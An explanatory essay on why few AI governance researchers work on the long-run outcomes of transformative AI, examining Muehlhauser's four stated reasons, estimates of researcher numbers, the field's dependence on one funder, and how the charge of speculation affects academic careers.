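# Why few AI governance researchers work on the long-run outcomes of transformative AI

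## The observation and the four reasons given for it

AI governance is the body of norms, policies, laws, politics and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and the study of these. Luke Muehlhauser ran the AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, published in December 2020, he reported the funder's sense that "relatively few people who work on AI governance share our focus" on improving the likely outcomes of transformative AI. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Muehlhauser found the scarcity understandable because, he wrote, the issues are speculative, lie beyond most actors' planning horizons, may be intractable until later, and may be impossible to forecast even in broad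 strokes.

The post explained to a general audience what Open Philanthropy funded and why, beginning with a success from another field. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The task force briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced legislation that year to help the successor states secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser concluded only that governing a technology can sometimes greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, not that AI resembles loose nuclear weapons.

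The contrast is useful all the same, because none of the four obstacles stood in the task force's way. The weapons existed, there were more than 27,000 of them, and the state that guarded them was falling apart that year. Someone who wanted to study transformative AI in 2020 had nothing so solid to work with. Here are the four reasons in plain words, each with a question that a researcher might drop because of it (the questions are illustrations, as Muehlhauser gives none):

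- The issues are speculative: the answers rest on assumptions about machines that nobody has built, so evidence can settle very little. A legal scholar might wonder whether digital minds should be able to own property, and then decide that no journal would know how to referee the paper.
- They lie beyond the planning horizon of most actors, meaning how far ahead a person or body looks when it decides what to spend time and money on. How should a state fund itself if wages, and the taxes on them, dwindle over thirty years? A finance ministry that budgets three years at a time is unlikely to commission the study.
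- They may be intractable until a later time. What would inspectors have to check to verify a treaty that limits the most powerful AI systems? That depends on how those systems work and what hardware they run on, and a sensible person might wait until somebody knows.
- They may be impossible to forecast even in broad strokes. Will transformative AI gather power into one government or company, or spread it around? If no method does better than guessing, there are other topics.

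Muehlhauser's sentence ends in "etc.", so he did not mean the list to be complete. He states that the issues are speculative and beyond most planning horizons, but says only that they *may* be intractable or impossible to forecast. The reason about planning horizons differs somewhat from the others because it concerns ministries, companies and funders rather than the questions themselves. A scare or an election could change those horizons within months.

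Muehlhauser presented the observation as "our sense" and cited no survey or headcount. A funder that had spent years looking for people to pay is well placed to notice a shortage of them, though any funder is also inclined to think its own priority neglected. Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, likewise called AI governance new and relatively neglected, but he was describing the whole field, not its long-run part. Muehlhauser's observation also describes 2020. In 2026 Emily Oehlsen, the president of Coefficient Giving, credited him and two colleagues in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* with having focused on these problems "well before the rest of the world caught up".

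### What the terms mean

The term "transformative AI" is older than the 2020 post. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first gave a rough definition: AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. He then gave a more detailed version, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

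- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- They could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- A technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of the change.

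These criteria for transformative AI concern a system's impact on the world, or abilities that would very probably lead to one. They don't require the system to work in a particular way, be conscious or be good at everything. In Muehlhauser's example, the United States and Russia use a few narrow AI systems to automate key parts of nuclear command and control, and this accidentally causes a large nuclear war. Those systems would count as transformative even if they could do nothing else. By the same logic, a machine cleverer than any human would not count if it sat in a locked laboratory and changed nothing.

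That distinguishes transformative AI from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and from artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Karnofsky expected that anything meeting either description would probably be transformative, but not the other way round. He wanted the looser term partly because narrower systems could bring their own benefits and dangers, and partly because his view of when transformative AI might arrive relied on there being many possible routes to it, some of which don't require copying all, or even most, of what the human brain does.

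Readers tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant something like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. To correct this, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death and both world wars.

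Defining a technology by its impact makes the definition hard to apply, however. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious when a change would count as comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Even if the threshold were clear, someone choosing a research topic couldn't tell from looking at an AI system whether it would meet it, though a historian could judge with some confidence afterward. The definition keeps the subject open to every kind of machine, but it also makes the subject easier to dismiss as speculative. Lawmakers have a related difficulty, since they need something they can measure before the harm happens. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of 101 definitions across 69 terms, places transformative AI among the terms that refer to effects on society, and concludes that terms built around specific dangerous capabilities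 are probably a better basis for regulation.

Long-run outcomes are the lasting state of the world that transformative AI leads to, such as who holds power, whether humanity survives and how well people live. "Long-run" refers to how long the outcomes last, and they could be decided soon. For example, if a government used AI next year to make itself impossible to remove, that would be a long-run outcome.

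Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, was Open Philanthropy's motive for working on AI. In the footnotes to Open Philanthropy's post, Muehlhauser says he often wrote "transformative AI" because he hoped it was more concrete than a phrase like "AI systems of likely longtermist importance". But someone who cares only about people alive today also has plenty of reason to worry about transformative AI if they expect those people to live through it.

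Nobody can work on "the lasting state of the world" directly, so the field talks about intermediate goals. These are sooner achievements, such as a law or a safety standard, that people pursue because they expect them to improve long-run outcomes. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* places them between a high-level aim, like reducing the risk of an AI accident that threatens humanity's existence, and a particular intervention. For example, getting AI developers to accept outside testing before they release a model would be an intermediate goal, while drafting a clause for one bill that requires such testing would be an intervention. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from sign uncertainty, which is not knowing whether achieving an intermediate goal would do good or harm overall.

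### What "few" could refer to

"Few people work on long-run outcomes" could mean that few people are motivated by those outcomes, that few papers are about them, or that little work improves them.

Research on a present-day problem could improve long-run outcomes even if the researchers aren't thinking about them. For example, a team that wants fair hiring now might give a hiring tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and find that it ranks some names lower. If the method spread, and regulators got used to demanding such tests and companies to passing them, a government that later faced transformative AI would already have inspectors, legal powers and working habits that it would otherwise have to improvise.

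A political philosopher might write a book about who should hold power once AI does most of the work. Ordinary people have always had some leverage because employers need workers and armies need soldiers. If neither need remains, the owners of the machines may be able to ignore everyone else. The philosopher's motive and the book's subject both concern the long run, but the book's effect is unpredictable. It may go unread, or it may persuade a government to centralise control of AI in a way that turns out badly.

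Muehlhauser's sentence is about motive, since he says that few people share a "focus". He denies that this means helpful work is scarce. He suspects that a substantial amount of AI governance work has raised the odds of good outcomes, whether or not transformative AI was the reason for doing it, and his examples include data on semiconductor supply chains. He adds in a footnote that each example presumably helped only by a very small amount, and that there is usually some doubt about whether it helped at all. He says little about the number of papers on long-run outcomes, only that some of the work Open Philanthropy funds will analyse very long-run impacts explicitly, while much of it will deal with more immediate and tractable issues.

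Other writers in the field have run into the same ambiguity. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an overview from 2022, defines its subject as AI governance work motivated by concern for AI's very long-term impacts, and guesses that about 60 people do it. It then lists example projects and the organisations behind them. A reader commented that many of the people involved had no such motive. Very few staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank on the list, worked from that motive, although longtermists found its reports useful.

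This affects any attempt to measure the neglect. Counting people by motive misses the hiring-tool team. Counting papers by subject is easier, but it also misses that team, and it fully counts a paper about the year 2100 even if the paper helps nobody. Counting the work that helps would be best, but researchers disagree about what helps. The four reasons also don't affect all three counts equally, because they can stop someone from caring or writing about long-run outcomes but give the hiring-tool team no reason to stop its work.

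### Explaining neglect and justifying it

Explaining why so few people do this work does not settle the normative question of whether neglecting it is a mistake, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose an official ignores a problem that may arrive in fifteen years because their minister faces an election in two. The minister's planning horizon fully explains the neglect, but it has no bearing on whether the problem deserves attention. If anything, it suggests that officials will neglect such problems even when they deserve attention.

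A reason can explain the neglect even when it is false. A researcher who wrongly believes that a question is intractable will avoid it just as surely as one who is right. Showing that a reason *explains* the neglect requires evidence that people believe it, or that it shapes their incentives, and that they would act differently without it. Showing that it *justifies* the neglect requires evidence that it is true and a further argument that fewer people should do the work because of it. Surveys and career histories might supply the evidence about beliefs and incentives, but they can't show whether the beliefs are correct.

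The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng gave a well-known example of a reason meant both to explain researchers' choices and to justify them. In a remark that Karnofsky quotes, Ng compared preventing AI from "turning evil" to combating overpopulation on Mars, and said that the problem was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that." This explains Ng's own choices well, but it justifies them only if such AI really is far away and nothing done early would help. Karnofsky thought that Ng might be right about some forms of advanced AI, but could find no systematic argument for putting them hundreds of years off.

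Muehlhauser's word "understandable" falls somewhere between explaining and excusing. He clearly didn't think the four reasons should deter everybody, since he was paying people to do the work. He seems to grant that a reasonable person could look at these problems and choose another career, but that judgement about individuals doesn't carry over to the field as a whole. A thousand researchers can each have a decent reason to work on something else, such as a three-year grant or a preference for questions with data, and the result can be that nobody works on an important question. The four reasons would justify that result only if they showed that one more person would achieve less on the question than elsewhere.

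## How many people do this work, and who pays for it

*The longtermist AI governance landscape* gives a 2022 guess of about 60 people, the nearest thing to a headcount for Muehlhauser's observation. It doesn't explain how the number was reached. According to a comment under the overview, people with a longtermist motive made up most or all of the staff at only a few places, such as the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy's own AI team, and were not a majority at DeepMind or OpenAI. A careful count would therefore have been difficult, because adding up staff lists would have given the wrong answer and someone would have had to find out each person's motives.

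Stephen McAleese's estimates are much larger because they cover non-technical AI safety, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the field at about 100 full-time equivalents. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full-time work, or several people's part-time work adding up to it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put it at about 500, alongside 600 in technical research. It also found that the number of researchers with the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar had grown from 45 to over 300.

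Those figures don't measure work on long-run outcomes, so they don't show that Muehlhauser's observation is out of date. Researchers choose their own Google Scholar labels, and "AI governance" fits someone who audits welfare algorithms just as well as someone who studies treaties on superintelligence. The figure of 500 needs a closer look.

### Recounting the 2025 figure

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web. He then went through their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Where only some of the staff seemed to work on AI safety, he guessed the fraction. He told a reader that each final figure was "an intuitive guess". The total of 500 is rounded from his table, which lists 45 organisations with 489 full-time-equivalent staff.

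This is a reasonable way to estimate the order of magnitude, but it probably exaggerates the growth. In 2022 McAleese found 21 research fellows at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, noted that many of them also worked elsewhere, and settled on an estimate of 5. In 2025 he listed 25. A member of the centre's staff then commented that perhaps a quarter of the 25 did work relevant to governing transformative AI, which would mean that the relevant staff had grown only from 5 to about 6.

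The founding dates in the table raise the same doubt. Organisations that existed by the end of 2022 have 294 of the 489 FTEs, nearly three times McAleese's estimate for the whole field that year. Some of them must have hired, but he also included more organisations the second time. The other 195 FTEs are at 20 organisations that started in 2023 or later, and 85 of those FTEs are at three government bodies: the European AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. So the field did grow, and a good part of the growth was governments hiring people to apply rules and test models.

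Getting from 489 to the number of people who work on long-run outcomes means taking some organisations out. A broad count might keep everyone who works on severe or society-wide risks from advanced AI, whatever their motive, and whether they do research, run campaigns or write rules:

| Step | FTEs |
|---|---|
| McAleese's table, 45 organisations | 489 |
| Leave out the European AI Office | −50 |
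| Leave out the AI Now Institute | −15 |
| Leave out Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI | −5 |
| Keep a quarter of the Leverhulme Centre (25 becomes 6) | −19 |
| Keep a quarter of the Ada Lovelace Institute (15 becomes 4) | −11 |
| **Broad count** | **389** |

The European AI Office makes the most difference to the total. It helps enforce the EU's AI Act, which covers much present-day software, but it also supervises the most powerful general-purpose models, and McAleese's figure of 50 may already be a guess at how many of its staff do relevant work. Adding the office back brings the total to 439. AI Now, a New York institute best known for its work on the present-day power of technology companies, is harder to classify than it seems, because who holds power is also a long-run question. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London body that studies how data and AI affect society, gets the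 same treatment as the Leverhulme Centre because the Leverhulme employee expected a similar overcount there.

Most of these 389 people still don't study how transformative AI might turn out in the long run. Some collect data on computer chips, and others organise protests. A narrow count would keep only research and policy analysis, and only at organisations whose main concern is transformative AI or the long-term future:

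| Organisation | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 40 |
| Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence | 12 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | 10 |
| Forethought | 8 |
| Leverhulme Centre (a quarter) | 6 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 5 |
| Rethink Priorities | 5 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 5 |
| AI Futures Project | 5 |
| Transformative Futures Institute | 4 |
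| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 3 |
| AI Impacts | 3 |
| **Narrow count** | **106** |

Other people would draw up this list differently. It omits campaign groups such as Pause AI (20) and ControlAI (10), whose members care a great deal about whether humanity survives but mostly don't do research. It also omits Open Philanthropy (15), since most of its staff choose grants, and the policy teams at OpenAI and DeepMind (10 each). It includes the AI Futures Project because it writes forecasts, although McAleese classes it as advocacy. It includes the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence largely because of its name.

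The total depends most on GovAI, which accounts for 40 of the 106 people and does plenty of policy research on the next few years. If only a quarter of its work concerns long-run outcomes, the total drops to 76. McAleese's table therefore suggests that between 15% and 22% of the people in it do research of the kind Muehlhauser had in mind. A total of 76 to 106 suggests growth since the 2022 guess of 60, but far less than fivefold. The comparison is loose because that guess was about people's motives and also covered people at AI companies and funders.

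These counts could still be too low. One commenter objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, and so had missed Chinese institutes and academics who do the work without the label. Another noticed that his estimates for past years keep rising as he discovers people who were already in the field, and suggested that the current technical count might be 50% to 100% too low. If the narrow count is too low by the upper end of that range, the true number is about 200 people worldwide.

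Technical safety has far more money, but it isn't a large field either. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

### The supply of people

Muehlhauser thought that part of the problem was a shortage of people with the motive. In 2021, writing for readers who already knew the field, he listed three bottlenecks that kept Open Philanthropy from spending on AI governance as fast as it wanted to. The first was that the world contains very few people sympathetic to longtermism, and fewer still with the interests, skills and experience to work on AI governance. (The other two concern the difficulty of knowing which intermediate goals to pursue.)

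Muehlhauser started his estimate from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. In a 2019 survey, 40% of them named the long-term future as their top cause. Another estimate put the number of active members at about 6,500, which gives 2,600 people. Muehlhauser rounded this to "a few thousand" who would call themselves primarily longtermist, and warned that it could be wrong in either direction. He compared this with the roughly 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States.

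Most of Open Philanthropy's AI governance money went to people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it. Total spending on AI governance is therefore a poor guide to how many people were thinking about the long run.

The shortage of longtermists only partly explains why the field is so small. If there were 2,600 of them and about 60 worked in AI governance, only around 2% had gone into it. Something else must have kept the other 98% away, whether a lack of the right skills, a preference for technical research or biosecurity, or one of Muehlhauser's four reasons.

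The pool probably matters less now than it did in 2021, because more people expect transformative AI within their own lifetimes and so don't need longtermism as a motive. Training has also expanded. GovAI took a record 74 people through its three-month fellowship in 2025, and alumni of its programmes have gone on to places including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. These are good places from which to influence policy, but they have immediate problems to deal with, so probably few of the alumni work mainly on what the world should look like in fifty years.

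Funding can create a supply of researchers, as it did in technical AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to what became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Even so, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, describes a severe shortage of talent in the field.

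### Dependence on one funder

The organisation that did most to create that supply also pays for most of the field. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of who gives what, estimates that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. The digest's figures for all funders add up to roughly $550 million, so Coefficient Giving's share was a little over 70%. This share is approximate because some money passes between funders and is counted twice, and because the $400 million excludes Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants.

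Most of Coefficient Giving's own money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. The Next Web reported that Coefficient Giving had directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014, overwhelmingly from the two of them.

The sums above cover AI safety of every kind. Coefficient Giving gave $157 million to technical research in 2025, up from $46 million the year before, which leaves perhaps $240 million for governance, training and everything else. It is unclear how much of that went to research on long-run outcomes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024.

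Coefficient Giving's share is likely to fall in 2026, but it is unclear by how much. The digest forecasts $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and about $780 million from the other funders whose plans it could estimate, including $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving's share would then be 56%. But its chief executive warned in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year. If it stayed at $400 million and the others gave what the digest forecasts, the share would be about a third.

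Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, compares a field funded mostly by one organisation to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, he recalls strategy meetings at which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. A question that the funder doesn't favour can be dropped at that point, before anyone applies for a grant. Lewars acknowledges that he has an interest here, because his business benefits when donors spread their money around. But the incentive he describes would exist regardless of his interest, and Coefficient Giving also wants other funders to correct its blind spots.

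Berger and Oehlsen say that the most important way this funder can help is by reducing the highest-stakes risks, such as catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance sought projects that would help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, with grants typically worth $200,000 to $2 million a year. The call covered strategic analysis as well as law and policy, so a good deal of long-run work could have qualified. But a researcher studying how people should share the wealth of an automated economy would have had to present the question as one about catastrophe or seek funding elsewhere.

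Sometimes the donors, rather than the grantmakers, have set the limit. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave some small areas and, by default, not enter new ones. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore whether digital minds could have interests that matter morally, and the organization gave this as an example of a new area that Good Ventures did not plan to fund. By October 2025 Good Ventures had changed its mind about digital minds and was also willing to consider, case by case, some work in "macrostrategy/futurism", a grant category close to long-run outcomes. Two donors, acting on their own preferences, had closed and then reopened the largest source of money for such questions in little more than a year.

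Politics has also limited some funding. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. But he called the boundaries fuzzy and said his team regularly recommended such work to other donors.

Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, when hardly any other philanthropist took the subject seriously. The field would almost certainly have been smaller without it, so it would be unfair to blame it for the scarcity of long-run research. It has also paid people who disagree with it. Berger and Oehlsen mention an essay contest on AI risk in which the top prize went to a paper that strongly challenged the funder's own thinking. Having more funders would not obviously be safer, because, as Lewars concedes, it raises the chance that at least one will back something harmful. The field depends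 on one funder partly because so few others wanted to pay, but this dependence also narrows the range of questions that its few researchers can get funding to study.

The next large source of money may narrow it in a different way. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, according to The Next Web. If they gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion a year, more than 60 times what the funders in the digest gave to AI safety in 2025. Even a small part of that could pay every researcher in the narrow count many times over. But some of those researchers would be studying whether AI companies and their owners will end up with too much power, and their salaries would depend on how much those companies are worth.

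### Preventing catastrophe and shaping what follows

If humanity gets through the arrival of superintelligence without a war, an engineered plague or a rogue AI, people would still have to settle who owns what AI systems produce, whether digital minds have rights, and who may use the resources of other planets. The answers could last for a very long time, and some could be much worse than others even if everyone survives. Work on good outcomes is about what people should do with the future that work on preventing catastrophe tries to protect.

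Forethought, a small research group that started in Oxford in mid-2024, argues that most explicitly longtermist work has aimed to avoid catastrophe, and that reaching a future close to the best possible one might matter even more. Its researchers look for a "viatopia", their term for a state of the world that is very likely to lead to a very good future, even if nobody can yet say what that future would be like. They also study how governments could control an automated military and how AI might change what people believe.

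Forethought has a stake in this claim, but the funding supports it. Besides its calls for proposals, Coefficient Giving has an AI fund, *Navigating Transformative AI*, whose page lists more than 570 grants under the aim of reducing the risk of global catastrophe and helping society to prepare for major advances in AI. The fund names technical safety, governance, training and projects for short timelines, although preparing society could cover almost anything. The headcounts also support the claim. Of the 12 organisations in the narrow count, only Forethought, with 8 FTEs, makes good outcomes a main subject. McAleese's technical table adds 2 more at Formation Research, which studies lock-in, where a regime or set of values becomes very hard to reverse. That makes 10 FTEs, although a few philosophers and economists at universities surely belong in the count too.

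Extreme concentration of power falls on both sides of this division. A coup carried out with AI would be a catastrophe, but preventing one also requires some idea of how people ought to share power afterwards. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, says in its profile of the problem, *Extreme power concentration*, that it knows of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations who work on the risk that AI will cause it, and fewer who do so full-time. A post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Extreme power concentration*, puts the full-time number at perhaps a dozen, mostly at Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI, where its author works.

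Career advice may help to keep the number low. 80,000 Hours ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but it recommends that most people keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly for now, because the subject is so new and a badly executed plan could backfire. It tells only those who are well placed to help that working on the problem is probably their best option. This advice may be wise, but it is unusual for a problem that so few people work on.

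Very little of the growth since 2020 has been in work on good outcomes. Of the 195 FTEs at organisations that McAleese dates to 2023 or later, only 5 are in the narrow count, all at the AI Futures Project. Forethought's 8 should be added to these, because he dates it by an older foundation with a similar name. Meanwhile, the Future of Humanity Institute, where much of this thinking began, closed in 2024. Several of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving staff on big-picture AI strategy left in 2025, among them Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, who co-founded Forethought. Coefficient Giving's chief executive took it as a good sign that such people now had other places to go. That is reasonable, but a move from a funder to a research group doesn't increase the total number of researchers.

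Some funders have begun to support this work since late 2025. Besides Good Ventures' change of mind, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists a Digital Minds Fund at Longview and a Swiss funder, Macroscopic, that supports research on AI welfare and on cooperation between advanced AI systems. Longview has also asked for proposals on extreme power concentration. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10 million to $30 million call from Coefficient Giving for work that helps advances in AI improve health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. This call is about benefits rather than disasters, though the benefits don't have to be long-lasting.

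Research on good outcomes needs little money by comparison. When Forethought announced itself, two wealthy donors had funded its work until about March 2026, and it was looking for another $1 million to $2 million, less than 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. People seem harder to find than money. In early 2026, Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered funding, expert advice and help setting up projects to anyone who wanted to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration or AI-enabled coups. It encouraged people to apply even if they lacked the right expertise and had no concrete idea of what to do.

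## How the charge of speculation keeps researchers away

At nearly every stage of an academic career, someone else has to approve a researcher's work, whether a supervisor, a referee, a hiring committee or a grant panel. These people judge research largely by checking it, and research on the long-run outcomes of transformative AI gives them little to check. Muehlhauser's first reason why so few researchers work on these outcomes is that the issues are speculative, which probably deters people mainly by making their work harder to get approved.

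### What a reviewer can check

Anna and Omar are imaginary doctoral students in political science. Anna studies a program that a city uses to flag possible welfare fraud. Omar asks whether a democracy could last once robots have replaced its soldiers, since rulers have so far needed an army willing to obey them.

Their supervisor asks what evidence they will use. Anna can request the city's records and compare the claims the program flagged with what investigators later found. Omar has historical cases of soldiers who refused to fire on crowds, but he also needs an assumption about whom the robots would obey, and the supervisor can't tell whether it is a good one. A supervisor who wants to help him might well suggest that he study police drones instead.

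Suppose Omar persists and submits a paper. Anna's referee can rerun her code, ask why she left out December and suggest a second city. Omar's referee can check his historical claims and whether his conclusion follows from his assumptions. But one referee may find those assumptions silly and another obvious, and no revision would settle the disagreement, because neither can test assumptions about a robot army. A journal that rejects most submissions can easily reject a paper like that.

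Most members of a hiring committee work in other specialities, so they rely on where candidates have published, how often they are cited and who wrote their references. Omar will probably have published in less familiar venues, and few senior professors know his subject well enough to recommend him. Grant panels want to know what their money will produce in three years. Anna can promise audits of three cities, which the panel can later count. Omar can promise a book, but the panel will have no way to confirm that its conclusions are right, even once he has written it.

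Policymakers are the last audience. An official can ask Anna how many people wrongly lost their benefits and act on the answer, but may dismiss Omar's subject before asking him anything. Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, quote Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy conversations often treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as either a pipe dream or a marketing ploy.

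Omar can fall far behind Anna even if nobody is hostile to him. If he had 70% of her chance at each of the five stages, he would have about a sixth of her chance of getting through all of them. He may also see this coming and choose to study police drones from the start. Then no journal or committee rejects him, and no record shows that a researcher gave up the question.

The effect is hard to measure, and the best-known evidence is about science in general. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely to end up among the most cited, but their citations came late, and they tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors. A committee that looked only at citations from the first few years would have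 undervalued them.

The study applies to speculative work only by analogy. An unusual combination of journals is not a claim about the future, and even a very novel chemistry paper reports an experiment that a referee can check. If institutions undervalue novel work that has data, they may well be harder on work that has none, but the study can't show that, or that Omar's paper is good.

Evidence about AI in particular is more impressionistic. Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University, write that the disciplines best placed to study long-term technological change often dismiss questions about it, especially when the questions seem to come from the technology industry. They cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wrote in 2007 that the vast majority of AI researchers in universities and companies were deeply sceptical of optimism like that in Ray Kurzweil's books. Kurzweil, an inventor,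 predicts that humans will merge with machine intelligence in the 2040s. But Goertzel was reporting an impression of his colleagues, and a researcher could reject Kurzweil's timetable and still think the governance of advanced AI worth studying.

According to Fisher and Severini, universities showed little interest in these questions, so people discussed them elsewhere and developed their own vocabulary and methods without academic criticism. The results looked amateurish to academics, which gave them another reason to stay away. Fisher and Severini hold the universities partly responsible. Their own paper on the future of AI, which appeared in an Oxford collection on AI in society, is written as a history of other people's predictions. This may be one way round the problem, because a referee can check a history.

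### How an "if" disappears

A referee may have a better reason to reject Omar's paper than being unable to check it. In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann criticised a style of argument that he found throughout the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement. The argument starts with a technology that might be possible and moves to a consequence that demands attention now, by which point the possibility looks inevitable. One of his examples, about AI, is the claim that if machines come to act more and more independently, we need to change our criminal codes to hold them responsible.

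Here is how Omar might fall into the same habit:

1. If robots replace soldiers, whoever commands the robots will be able to ignore the public.
2. Constitutions must therefore say who may command them.
3. Amending a constitution can take decades, so the drafting has to begin now.

Omar applies the "if" only to his first sentence, and by the third he is asking for somebody's time and money today. Suppose there is a 20% chance that robots replace soldiers within forty years, and a 50% chance that the robots' commanders could then ignore the public. The new clauses would have a 10% chance of being needed, and Omar writes as though it were 100%. A 10% chance of losing democracy may still justify a lot of drafting, but he would have to argue for that.

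Nordmann's complaint about the burden of proof is harder to answer. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI involves a big assumption that could prove false, so people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. To Nordmann, this means taking a possibility seriously merely because nobody can rule it out. There are endless possibilities that nobody can rule out, so such a rule doesn't help researchers choose which to study. He compares Bostrom's reasoning to that of creationists who demand absolute proof from biologists and, when they don't get it, ask for equal treatment.

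He thinks the response to global warming shows how people ought to proceed. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, without having to assume any scientific breakthrough. They then looked for ways to slow it, rather than calling for an ethics of life under water.

Nordmann also blames the critics of imagined technologies as much as their enthusiasts. Someone who argues at length against a technology concedes that it is coming, and so makes it more believable. This criticism applies well to people who warn about superintelligence. Michele Loi, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp (2025) make a similar point in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems. They argue that once people assume AGI is coming, they treat it as a constraint on every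 other policy, when they should treat it as an outcome that policy can promote or prevent. People then debate how to live with AGI instead of which AI systems they want. Fisher and Severini add that the belief can be self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that consider AGI inevitable will race to build it first.

The strongest version of the objection is that long-run research takes its premise from the companies that want to build the technology, gives them scholarly authority, and helps bring about the outcomes its researchers fear.

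Defenders of anticipatory ethics, which tries to identify the moral problems of a technology before it arrives, can accept that people drop the "if" and reply that the remedy is to put it back. An unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough, which is why people insure their houses against fire. And ethicists who waited until a technology was certain would often be too late to influence the important choices. This is a good answer to the charge of sloppy reasoning, but it doesn't settle which unlikely disasters to prepare for.

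The philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald accepts speculation about future technologies, provided that people who speculate make clear what kind of knowledge they are relying on. But he prefers to call it an exploratory branch of philosophy rather than applied ethics. For Omar, that label would be more honest but would probably mean fewer jobs, since a defence ministry is more likely to consult an applied ethicist than an exploratory philosopher.

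Refusing to speculate isn't neutral, since anyone who drafts a thirty-year defence plan that assumes human soldiers is also making a forecast. Sceptics of rapid change have been wrong too. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at about 72%. According to Fisher and Severini, the American figure is now around 92%. On this point Bostrom's sentence from 2006 seems more reasonable than Nordmann allowed, because Bostrom asks people only to consider the possibility, not to give it even odds.

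Nordmann accepts that some extrapolations are reasonable, and says that one can recognise them without judging the scenario itself, for example by seeing that it is the basis for research that somebody is already funding. Superintelligence meets that condition in 2026, so the test now favours the researchers. Toner testified that engineers at the big technology companies pursue AGI as an entirely serious goal, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that his company is confident it knows how to build AGI.

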